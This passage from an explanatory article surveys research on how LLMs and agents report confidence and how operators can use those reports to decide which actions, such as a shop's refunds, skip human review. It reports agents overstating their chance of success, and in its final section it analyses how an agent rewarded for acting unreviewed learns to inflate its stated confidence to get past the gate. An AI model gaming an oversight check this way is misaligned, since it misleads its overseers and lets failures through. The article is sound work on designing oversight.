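Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found an even weaker link between formats. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), on factual questions and math problems. The models' confidence on a 0–100 scale had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with their confidence in five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The labels again had little variation to match, because 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical ratings were 90 or higher.

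The same models could also choose to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for passing. Answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. At 90%, the expected score for answering is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 points. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had reported at least 90% confidence. In those cases, at least one of the two responses must have misrepresented the model's chance of being right, and an operator who had seen only the reported confidence would not have noticed.

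Words look better in translation. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) had two models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, translate from English into five languages and rate their confidence in each translated word, using either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The labels were much better calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.12 for Aya23, against 0.26 for numbers, and 0.09 for Llama3-70B, against 0.24. But the labels' calibration depends on the values the researchers assigned to them, in even steps from 0 to 1. The results for finding errors were mixed. On a score that rewards finding errors and penalizes false alarms, labels got 0.17 against 0.16 for numbers with Llama3-70B, but 0.10 against 0.13 with Aya23.

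Every number the models reported in that study was a multiple of 0.1, and 97% of Aya23's were multiples of 0.2. Aya23 therefore used about six levels whether Marashian and colleagues asked for words or numbers.

### A prompt that ruined the answers

The order of the questions can matter more than the format. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, on average 92% of their reports were 95 or higher. Two models never reported less than 50. AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, but these values depended on the few reports that weren't at the top of the scale.

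Cacioli then tried ten labels, with almost the same wording as in Kumaran's study, and most of the models stopped answering the questions properly. The models had got between 59% and 76% of the questions right with numbers, but five of the seven got fewer than 5% right with labels. The software could extract a usable response from the other two only 31% and 14% of the time.

The likely reason is that the labels came in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question. These instructions told the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, although it had not yet answered. In Kumaran's study, the model had already answered when it saw the labels, so the request could not affect the answer. Cacioli suggests that the cause may be the ten-level format, the wording of the labels or the ban on reasoning, and doesn't treat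 the result as a general failure of labels.

A larger model did much better at labelling its confidence in answers to trivia questions. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers and asked for one of ten labels. The model used both ends of the scale, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. Size may explain part of the difference from Cacioli's models, but the prompts also differed. On the harder factual questions in Kumaran's study, the same model's labels had an AUROC of only 0.56, so a format that works on one task may not work on another.

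### Tests of exactly three words

Only one of these studies, *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), used high, medium and low. It trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to report better confidence scores from 0 to 100, then asked them for one of the three words instead.

The training method adapts the Brier score. Before a model writes its confidence, it assigns a probability to every number it could write. The penalty is the average of those numbers' Brier scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model assigned an 80% probability to writing "90" and 20% to "50", the penalty is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.698. Li and colleagues prove that a model minimizes this penalty by always writing the number closest to its true chance of being right. Training reduced the average ECE from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model.

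When reporting confidence as high, medium or low, the trained models separated right from wrong answers better than the untrained models did, though slightly less well than when they used numbers. Li and colleagues suggest that the coarser scale caused the drop. The researchers didn't define the three words, so they could measure AUROC but not calibration.

No published test seems to compare three defined words with numbers on a current leading model. The indirect evidence is mixed. The coarsest numeric scale did worst in Dai and Wang's study, while ten labels did slightly better than numbers in Kumaran's. These studies also didn't measure what number a model would attach to an undefined "high". The strongest models tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the newest, and a new model may use the same words differently. Almost all the tasks were single questions, whereas an agent's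 confidence has to cover actions that depend on many earlier steps.

### Confidence and willingness to commit

Even if a model's reported confidence varies sensibly, it may not measure the chance of success. In the second part of Kumaran's study, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Reported confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, its AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Confidence calculated from the model's token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

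This could happen even if stated confidence is only a rough estimate of being right, because a model that withholds its answer whenever its confidence is low will make choices that closely match its confidence. To check, Kumaran removed the part of the label reports that the token probabilities could predict. What remained still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but had no consistent relation to correctness (median 0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect the model's tendency to commit to an answer, separately from the evidence for it. The test uses token probabilities as a stand-in for that evidence, which is reasonable for these four models but less so for models that reason at length. Four reasoning models showed a similar gap, with the choice predicted better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

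An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence labels four models reported helped predict when the models would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probabilities. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the labels did.

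This makes an agent's consistency weak evidence that it should be allowed to act without review. If someone asks the refund agent again and it stands by every refund it rated "high", the shop learns only that the agent is ready to commit, which the shop already knew from the ratings.

### Agreement among samples

An alternative is to run the model several times and see how often it gives the same answer. Ghosh and colleagues did this with ten runs per question and compared the results with reported confidence labels on 842 questions. They first adjusted both signals to match observed accuracy.

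| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution measures how much the success rate differs between confidence levels. It is the average squared gap between each level's success rate and the overall rate, weighted by the number of answers at each level. Agreement had worse calibration than the labels, but it had twice the resolution and therefore a better Brier score. An operator can correct the calibration using recorded outcomes, but measuring agreement over ten runs costs about ten times as much as a single run.

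Merdjanovska and colleagues found the opposite. When Qwen3-32B sorted texts and products into categories, agreement among four runs had an AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.661 for the model's stated confidence, and cost more than twice as much. The difference may come from the tasks and the number of runs. A model guessing at an open question will often give a different answer each time, but with only a few categories to choose from, it can easily repeat the same mistake. Four runs also allow only a few levels of agreement.

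Even ten runs are too few to support a strict threshold directly. If the refund agent would propose a given refund in 95% of runs, all ten will agree about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Agreement also measures consistency rather than correctness, so an agent that misreads the refund policy the same way every time will produce perfect agreement. The method works best when software can easily tell whether two proposals are the same. Refund amounts are easy to compare, but two different edits to a program may do the same thing.

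Ten runs might cost the shop a few cents each, far less than a $4 review. The shop could send a refund to a person for review when the runs disagree, and otherwise rely on the stated confidence level. It could test on past refunds whether the combination works better than either signal alone.

### Asking for a report and screening it

The shop already has definitions of success and of the three levels, so it can put both in the question:

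> An agent has proposed the refund below but has not issued it. The refund succeeds if the customer was owed it, the amount is correct and nobody reverses it within 30 days. How likely is it to succeed? Choose one: high (98% or more), medium (at least 90% but below 98%), low (below 90%), no estimate.

This question should go in a separate call, after the agent has decided on the refund, with the order records that the agent used. A separate call protects the agent's work from the kind of interference Cacioli found, and it may not lose much information. When Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues altered Gemma 3's internal activity at different points, they found that the model had already assessed its answer just after writing it, before reaching the request for a confidence report. The wording above also doesn't reveal whether the model is judging its own proposal. Marashian and colleagues left this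 out of their prompts to avoid bias, though they didn't test whether it made a difference.

The shop should first try the question on refunds that people review anyway. If it also asks for a number in another separate call, it can compare the two formats on the same refunds. A simple count of the answers will reveal several problems:

- One level or number may cover nearly everything, as with Gemma 4's reports of 100.
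- The agent may never use one of the levels.
- Many responses may be missing or in the wrong format. In Kumaran's study, Gemma 3 gave a usable number for only 307 of 500 science questions. The gate should send such cases to a person.
- The agent's success rate may fall once the shop adds the question, which would mean that the question is interfering with the work.

Next comes a check on whether the report carries enough information to be worth calibrating. Cacioli adapted one from the tests that psychologists use to spot invalid questionnaires. It divides reports at 50% confidence and then applies these rules in order:

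1. If the report has fewer than three distinct values, or more than 95% of reports are on one side of the cut, it is invalid.
2. If there are fewer than five cases in any of the four groups (successes and failures, each with high and low confidence), there isn't enough data.
3. If at least half the successes got low confidence, the report is invalid.
4. If at least 95% of the failures got high confidence, the report is invalid.
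5. If successes got low confidence more often than failures did, by more than five percentage points, the report points the wrong way and is invalid.

The last three rules also require that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. All seven of Cacioli's models failed the screen when they reported numbers.

A gate for an agent that usually succeeds needs a different cut. None of the shop's three groups of refunds has a success rate below 80%, so an agent that reported every probability perfectly would always be above 50%, and the first rule would reject it. The shop should instead divide the reports at the boundary that matters for its gate, between "high" and everything else. If the agent applies the definitions correctly, the 10,000 refunds fall into four groups:

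| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 4,975 | 25 |
| Any other report | 4,510 | 490 |

Half the reports are now on each side of the threshold. Only 5% of the failures got "high", far below the limit of 95%. Successes got a lower report 48% of the time, much less often than failures, as they should. But 48% is just under the limit in the third rule, even though these reports are perfect. A strict threshold always holds up many actions that would have succeeded, so the shop should accept that share as a consequence of review and drop the third rule. It can also relax the requirement for three distinct values, since a gate with one threshold needs only two levels.

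The rule about small groups determines the minimum size of the trial. If 25 in 10,000 refunds are failures rated "high", the shop would need about 2,000 refunds to expect five such failures. Reviewing 2,000 refunds costs $8,000, but the shop is already paying that if people still check every refund.

The screen is easy to pass. A confidence report that was "high" for 90% of failures could pass, and no shop would want to use it to decide which refunds skip review. If the report fails, the shop has to change the question or the scale, or use token probabilities or agreement among runs instead. It then has to screen the new signal before choosing which values let a refund go through without review.

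## Whether confidence predicts that an action will succeed

An agent's confidence report can pass this test and still be a poor guide to whether its actions will succeed. When researchers asked agents to judge finished coding work by the same model, the agents predicted more than twice as many successes as there were, and their confidence barely distinguished successes from failures. Operators can still use such reports to decide which actions need review, but only after measuring how often each type of action succeeds at each confidence level.

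### How an action differs from an answer

The success of an action depends partly on what happens after the agent chooses it, whereas a factual answer is right or wrong as soon as the model writes it. A refund agent may choose the correct amount, see the payment service time out, try again and refund the customer twice. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found that an agent operating ordinary software could succeed at a task once, then fail when it repeated the task with the same model. Reliability depended on how clearly people had specified the task and how much the agent's behavior varied between runs.

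Some actions do irreversible harm. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes agents that treat a "Confirm Delete" button like a "Next" button, so a dangerous action runs at the same confidence threshold as a harmless one. It proposes classifying every command as read-only, recoverable or destructive, and argues that a confidence threshold alone is never enough for destructive commands. The cost formula raises the threshold as failures become more harmful, but for some actions the threshold is so high that an operator could never collect enough outcomes to show that the agent meets it.

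Success is also harder to define. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, counts a code change as correct if it passes automated tests. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human developers, the agents could not revise their work after feedback. Even so, an agent that was correctly 98% sure of passing the tests might have had only about an even chance of producing an acceptable change.

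An agent may recognize a problem and not act on it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks that it should have declined, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26 of those. In some of the other 28, it may have failed only to give the right reason, but the gap is a good argument for enforcing the confidence test with software outside the agent.

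### Ten "high" steps

If an agent takes ten independent steps and each has a 98% chance of success, all ten succeed only 82% of the time (0.98^10). On the shop's scale, each step is "high" but the whole task is "low", because 82% is below 90%. Each step would need a success rate of about 99.8% for the whole task to reach 98%.

Steps are rarely independent, so multiplying the confidence in each step can give the wrong chance that all of them succeed, even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. If two steps both succeed when the coin lands heads, each has a 50% chance and multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, multiplying still gives 25%, but the true chance is zero.

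By the same reasoning, the ten-step task succeeds between 80% and 98% of the time. It fails 20% of the time if no two steps ever fail together, and 2% of the time if all ten always fail together. The 82% figure for independent steps is near the bottom of this range. An agent's errors probably tend to occur together, so the true rate is likely to be higher than 82%, and it can be higher still if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes.

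If a failed task costs $200 and a review costs $4, reviewing a step with a 98% chance of success costs as much as it saves, so it might be reasonable to let all ten steps run without review. But if the steps are independent, the whole task has an expected loss of about $37. A single $4 review of the whole task could prevent most of that loss if it happens before anything irreversible. An operator should therefore ask for a confidence report on the task as well as on each step.

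Current models' accuracy can fall quickly as tasks get longer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested one leading model from each of six laboratories on 41 financial questions, asking each question three times. The models had to find the answers in a folder of documents. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, they got 92% to 100% of the answers right on questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% on those that needed five. Each model gave only 21 answers to the questions with five look-ups, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

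### What coding agents predict about their work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of agents' confidence in their coding. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. In another version, the second agent looked for bugs in the finished work before giving its estimate.

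| Model | Actual success rate | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models ranked tasks by likely success slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information beforehand. Seeing a plausible but wrong solution may have raised their confidence. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, and GPT's score of 0.62 has a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

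Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence. The share of failed tasks that had been given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. But for GPT, the search lowered predictions for successes and failures by about the same amount. It reduced GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30, while adjusting the original predictions to match recorded outcomes reduced it to 0.01. The adjusted predictions still wouldn't be a useful test for letting an agent act without review, because their AUROC is only 0.58.

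Claude's average predicted chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters. The drop was nearly the same whether the task went on to succeed or fail. A gate based on these predictions would send more and more steps to a person as the task went on, without getting much better at identifying the bad ones.

Confidence seems to predict success better on questions than on actions. Manifund's *A benchmark for whether AI agent actions can be gated*, a funding proposal by a developer who maintains a tool of this kind, reports an AUROC of 0.71 across 321,105 answers from 15 chat models, ranging from 0.57 for Mixtral to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The developer had found no evidence that the same method works on actions. In a small test of 2,004 decisions by two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, confidence was also informative on structured questions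 but offered little on software engineering.

### What the confidence of an agent picks up

Training can improve an agent's confidence reports, but part of the improvement may come from information the operator already has. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict at each step whether it would complete its task in simulated household chores, text games and online shopping. Training raised AUROCs from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79–0.86, and beat the trained agent on the chores and the games. Lin and colleagues likewise found that the stated confidence of four models did not consistently beat a prediction based on the step number. Anyone testing a gate should therefore check whether confidence adds anything to the step number and the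 type of action, which the operator already has.

In live tests, the confidence of Hathidara's trained agent at the first step predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much worse at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such confidence can help decide which tasks to give to a person, but it is less useful for detecting that an agent has just made a mistake on a task it usually completes.

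A model's internal activity may predict success better than its output does. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter coding model on command-line, database and Python tasks. Token probabilities predicted success with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.63, and the best method based on internal activity reached 0.71 to 0.84. Operators who rent a model from a commercial service usually can't use this method.

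### How tools and surroundings change confidence

The tool an agent uses can make it more or less overconfident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's average confidence on questions it got wrong across three conditions: without tools, when prompted to use a tool, and after training to use the tool.

| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
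|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ) | web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| General knowledge (HotpotQA) | web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Competition math (AIME 2024) | code interpreter | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Math problems (MATH-500) | code interpreter | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, probably because search results are noisy and often contain something that seems to support a wrong answer. Running code made it less confident in them, since a program that crashes or prints an impossible result is clear evidence of a mistake, but its confidence in wrong answers was still close to 90%. The model has only 3 billion parameters, so larger models are more likely to show changes in the same direction than changes of the same size.

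In Sánchez's audit, the six models answered 83% to 89% of the questions correctly when given a folder of only relevant documents. Adding irrelevant documents reduced accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, which would make any confidence threshold useless. An audit of the automatic grader found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the grader scored answers, so small differences between the models may not be real.

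Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. In a separate quiz about charts and tables, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98%, but GPT was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%.

For one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running out of search budget was a better warning sign. It answered 88% of the questions correctly when it stopped searching on its own, and 44% when it had to answer because the budget had run out. A gate can check the logs for this without asking the model anything.

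### Overstated confidence that still ranks tasks

Stated confidence can be far too high and still help an operator choose between tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then tried to prove or disprove them all. The researchers excluded 13 that had already been solved or were flawed in their statement. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability was 61.7%, and it solved 9 (10.3%).

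| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved 9 of the 87 conjectures, but it would have solved about 54 if its stated probabilities had been correct. Its Brier score would have been better if it had answered 50% every time. The AUROC was 0.714, however, so the ranking was still somewhat informative. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). Someone with limited time could have tried those 17 first and found almost half the solutions with a fifth of the attempts.

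This ranking would not help with a gate that requires a 98% success rate, because even among the conjectures rated at 80% or more, only 3 of 9 succeeded. The ranking is also uncertain because it rests on nine solutions, several of which used the same idea.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' reported confidence is useful for ranking, but not as a probability until someone has corrected it against outcomes. One explanation it offers is that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to rather than criticize them.

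### Fitting a gate to recorded outcomes

An operator can replace the agent's idea of "high" with the success rate that "high" has actually had. The shop would do this while people still review every action:

1. Record each proposed action with its type, its reported confidence and its outcome, under normal working conditions. If a reviewer changes a proposal, record whether the original would have succeeded.
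2. Divide the records into two halves, keeping all the steps of one task in the same half.
3. In the first half, calculate the success rate for each combination of action type and confidence level, and choose the combinations that look good enough to run without review.
4. Check those combinations against their thresholds in the second half, which played no part in choosing them.

The held-out half is necessary because some combinations will look good by luck, and the shop is most likely to choose those. The table gives invented results for the second half, including results for two combinations that the shop would probably have dropped after the first.

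| Action and report | Cases | Failures | Success rate | 95% lower limit | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits, "high" | 400 | 4 | 99.0% | 97.7% | 90% | run |
| Credits, "medium" | 300 | 15 | 95.0% | 92.4% | 90% | run |
| Undisputed refunds, "high" | 1,000 | 10 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98% | run |
| Undisputed refunds, "medium" | 600 | 24 | 96.0% | 94.4% | 98% | review |
| Disputed refunds, "high" | 100 | 1 | 99.0% | 95.3% | 98% | review |
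| Payouts, "high" | 200 | 0 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.9% | review |

The lower limit allows for luck, because results this good would occur less than 5% of the time if the true success rate were below it. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that manage wireless networks, with a limit on the rate of unsafe actions for each class of action and range of scores. It also ensures that a riskier score never gets a more favorable limit than a safer one.

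Both kinds of refund succeeded 99% of the time when the agent reported "high", but only the undisputed ones have enough cases to show that their true rate is at least 98%. Showing the same for disputed refunds would take about 240 cases with no more than one failure. For payouts, the shop would need 2,995 successes in a row to show a success rate of 99.9%. At 100 payouts a month, that would take two and a half years, so a person should keep reviewing payouts.

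Checking several combinations increases the chance of passing a bad one. The four realistic candidates are both levels of credits and the two kinds of "high" refund. If the shop allows each a 1.25% chance of wrongly passing, the total chance is at most 5%. The undisputed refunds still pass this stricter test, because a group with a true success rate of 98% would have ten or fewer failures in 1,000 only about 1% of the time.

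The Manifund proposal recommends judging the finished gate by its catch rate, which is the share of bad actions it stops, and its false-block rate, which is the share of good actions it stops. If the agent applied the shop's definitions perfectly, its refund gate would catch 95% of the failures and block 48% of the good refunds. Sending a random half of all refunds to review would give about 50% for both, which any useful gate has to beat.

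The shop can compare a new task with similar past ones instead of defining the action types by hand. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find the 50 past tasks that most resemble the new one and had a similar stated confidence, then calculate the share that succeeded. The model is given these records and makes a new estimate, and the final score is the average of that estimate and the past success rate. When agents declined the 10% of tasks with the lowest scores, the success rate on the rest rose by up to 8.7 percentage points.

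### Cut-offs with a statistical guarantee

A gate based on low, medium and high confidence has only four possible cut-offs. It can allow no actions, only those rated "high", those rated "high" or "medium", or all of them. Suppose the shop has outcomes for 2,000 refunds from an agent that applies the definitions correctly.

| Refunds that run without review | Number | Failures | Failure rate among them | (Failures + 1) ÷ 2,001 |
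|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 0.05% |
| "High" | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.30% |
| "High" and "medium" | 1,600 | 23 | 1.4% | 1.20% |
| All | 2,000 | 103 | 5.2% | 5.20% |

In conformal risk control, the operator sets a limit α and picks the loosest cut-off whose figure in the last column is at most α. The expected share of future refunds that run without review and fail is then at most α. This holds for samples of any size because the extra 1 in the formula counts the next, unseen action as a failure. *CORA* (2026) uses this method to limit harmful actions by agents that operate phone apps. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) explains that the method can limit the average of any loss that only rises or only falls as the cut-off rises, so it could also limit a loss in dollars.

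At α = 1%, the shop can let only "high" refunds run. The expected failure rate is then about 0.3%, which leaves most of the allowance unused because the rate at the next cut-off is 1.20%. If the agent reported its confidence as a number and used enough different values, the shop might also be able to let the safest "medium" refunds run. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) found that a small model used only 8 different confidence values in 10,705 answers, which would allow nine cut-offs.

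The limit is a share of all proposed actions, including those that a person reviews. *CORA* says a 1% limit means that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but its formula doesn't guarantee that. If a gate lets 10% of actions run without review and 5% of those fail, the failures are 0.5% of all proposed actions. The gate therefore meets the limit even though one in 20 unreviewed actions fails.

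The other main method, Learn then Test, can directly limit the failure rate among unreviewed actions. For each cut-off, the operator calculates how likely results at least as good as those observed would be if the true failure rate were at the limit. Suppose the limit is 2%. If 5 of 1,000 "high" refunds failed, the cut-off passes, because one would expect 20 failures at a 2% rate and 5 or fewer would almost never happen. If 23 of the 1,600 "high" and "medium" refunds failed, the wider cut-off doesn't pass, because one would expect 32 failures and 23 or fewer would happen about 6% of the time. That is more than the usual 5% threshold, so the shop can't rule out a failure rate above 2% and lets only "high" refunds run without review.

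Learn then Test gives a stronger guarantee than conformal risk control. It has a 95% probability of drawing a sample that leads the shop to a cut-off within the limit, whereas conformal risk control meets its limit only on average over many possible samples. Having few cut-offs makes the tests easier to pass. The shop can test them from strictest to loosest, stopping at the first that fails, and allow the full 5% chance of error in each test. If it divided the 5% evenly among the 101 cut-offs on a 0–100 scale, each test would be allowed only about 0.05%.

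A gate can meet a guarantee on its failure rate and still cost more than necessary. At α = 2%, conformal risk control would let the "medium" refunds also run without review, although 3% of them fail and reviewing them is cheaper. The shop should use the cost formula to decide which refunds to review, and the guarantee to check that the total failure rate is acceptable.

Conformal risk control assumes that the recorded and future actions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. Learn then Test, as used here, assumes that they are independent and come from the same source. Steps within one task break both assumptions because a single misunderstanding can cause many failures. A thousand steps from 20 tasks may therefore be little better evidence than 20 independent steps. *CASEL* (2026) avoids this problem by using one random step from each of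 40,000 recorded tasks. The guarantee also no longer holds if the agent receives different kinds of requests from those in the sample.

A valid guarantee for single steps does not guarantee that the whole task will succeed. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, therefore sets the threshold by running complete tasks and counting how many succeed. A three-level report suits this approach because only three thresholds let any actions run: high confidence only, medium or high, and any level. Since some trials will fail, the operator should run them in a test environment or on tasks whose effects are easy to reverse.

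## Agents that gain by reporting high confidence

A threshold fitted to past outcomes works only while the agent keeps reporting confidence in the same way, and training can change how it reports. Suppose a developer rewards the shop's agent for every refund it completes, and a refund that goes to review counts as unfinished. If a refund reported at 98% skips review and one reported at 97% doesn't, an agent that reports 98% earns more than an equally good one that reports 97%. Training reinforces behavior that earns more reward, so the reported confidence will tend to drift upward even though nobody asked for it to be inflated.

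Scoring an agent's confidence reports with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, normally rewards honest reporting. Lovén and colleagues show that this no longer holds once the same report also decides whether the agent may act.

### Why a scoring rule fails at a gate

In their model, the agent's payoff from an action is

V = w_C·S(r, p) + w_A·q(r)·R

- p is the true probability that the action succeeds, which the agent knows and the operator doesn't.
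- r is the confidence that the agent reports.
- S(r, p) is the expected accuracy score. For the Brier score it is −(r − p)², apart from a term that the report can't change.
- q(r) is the probability that the gate lets the action run after a report of r.
- R is the reward for carrying out the action, from 0 to 1. The agent gets none of it if the gate stops the action.
- w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and on acting alone.

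Without the second term, the agent does best by reporting r = p. With a step-shaped gate, q(r) is 0 below the threshold t and 1 from t upward. If p is below t, the agent can report p, which costs nothing in accuracy but earns no task reward. Or it can report exactly t, which costs w_C(t − p)² and earns w_A·R. Inflating pays whenever

w_A·R > w_C(t − p)²

The penalty for overstating confidence shrinks with the square of the gap between the agent's actual confidence and the threshold, while the reward for acting without review stays the same. So however heavily the developer weights accuracy, the agent always gains by overstating its confidence in some actions that are close to the threshold.

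Suppose w_C is 1 and w_A·R is 0.01. The agent then gains by inflating its confidence in any action whose chance of success is within 10 percentage points of the threshold. At the shop's threshold of 98%, the agent reports 98% for the unusual refunds, which succeed 97% of the time, and the monthly cost rises from $25,000 to $31,000. If w_A·R is 0.04, the range widens to 20 points. The agent then inflates its reports on the disputed refunds too, nothing goes to review, and the monthly cost is $103,000.

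A gradual gate leads the agent to inflate its reports over a range of confidence levels. If the chance of approval rises steadily from 0 at a report of 90% to 1 at 100%, and w_A·R is again 0.01, an agent whose true confidence is 92% reports 97%. An operator who knew this could subtract the five points, but a gradual gate also lets some bad actions through and stops some good ones.

An agent may not learn to inflate its confidence reports immediately. If it can skip review only when its reported confidence reaches a threshold, a slightly higher report brings no extra reward while it remains below that threshold. An honest agent whose reports change only in tiny steps during training can therefore stay honest. If its reports vary from one attempt to the next, some will cross the threshold by chance, and training will reward them.

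### The three-way impossibility

Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent can't do all of the following:

- always choose the action with the highest reward (helpfulness)
- always report that action's true probability of success (calibration)
- always act without review (autonomy)

The proof assumes that the accuracy score is strictly proper, meaning that only reporting the true probability gets the best expected score, and that the most rewarding action sometimes has a probability of success below the threshold. If the agent reports that probability honestly, the action goes to review. The agent can accept the review, report a higher probability, or choose a safer and less useful action if there is one. With a step-shaped gate, it can fully achieve any two of the three goals by giving up the third.

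This follows almost directly from the definitions, and an operator who installs a gate has already decided against full autonomy. A more useful result is that a gate can't separate good actions from bad ones perfectly if its chance of approval rises linearly with reported confidence, whereas a sharp threshold sometimes can, even though it gives agents a reason to overstate their confidence.

The theorem requires the agent to report the true probability for each action, which is stricter than being right on average. An agent that reported the average of 98.6% for every refund, routine or unusual, would get them all through the gate with an ECE close to zero.

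One response is to expect agents to inflate their reports and to require a higher confidence to compensate. If actions with at least an 85% chance of success should run and w_A·R is 0.01, the operator can require a report of 95%. Agents with a true probability between 85% and 95% will report 95%, while those below 85% will not, because the penalty would exceed the reward. The gate then allows exactly the actions that should run, although many of the reports are false.

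At 98% there is almost no room to raise the bar. When w_C is 1, even requiring a report of 100% works only if w_A·R is at most 0.02², or 0.0004. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) extends the method to every strictly proper score, and the logarithmic score helps here because it penalizes this kind of exaggeration more heavily. Reporting 99.9% when the truth is 98% lowers the agent's expected score by 0.00036 under the Brier score and by 0.041 under the logarithmic score, over a hundred times as much. With either score, the operator has to know what approval is worth to the agent, and one bar may not suit actions with different rewards. If the agent can report only low, medium or high confidence, the operator also cannot raise the bar above "high".

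### What happened in experiments

Lovén and colleagues tested the model by selecting answers rather than by training. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, produced up to 32 answers to each of 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks, and software kept the answer with the highest payoff. They varied the number of answers to choose from, the ratio of w_A to w_C, the threshold and the random seed, which gave 6 × 6 × 3 × 5 = 540 configurations. They calculated confidence from token probabilities because stated confidence hardly varied. In an earlier run, 93% of the selected answers had a stated confidence of 100%, and the rest had 95%.

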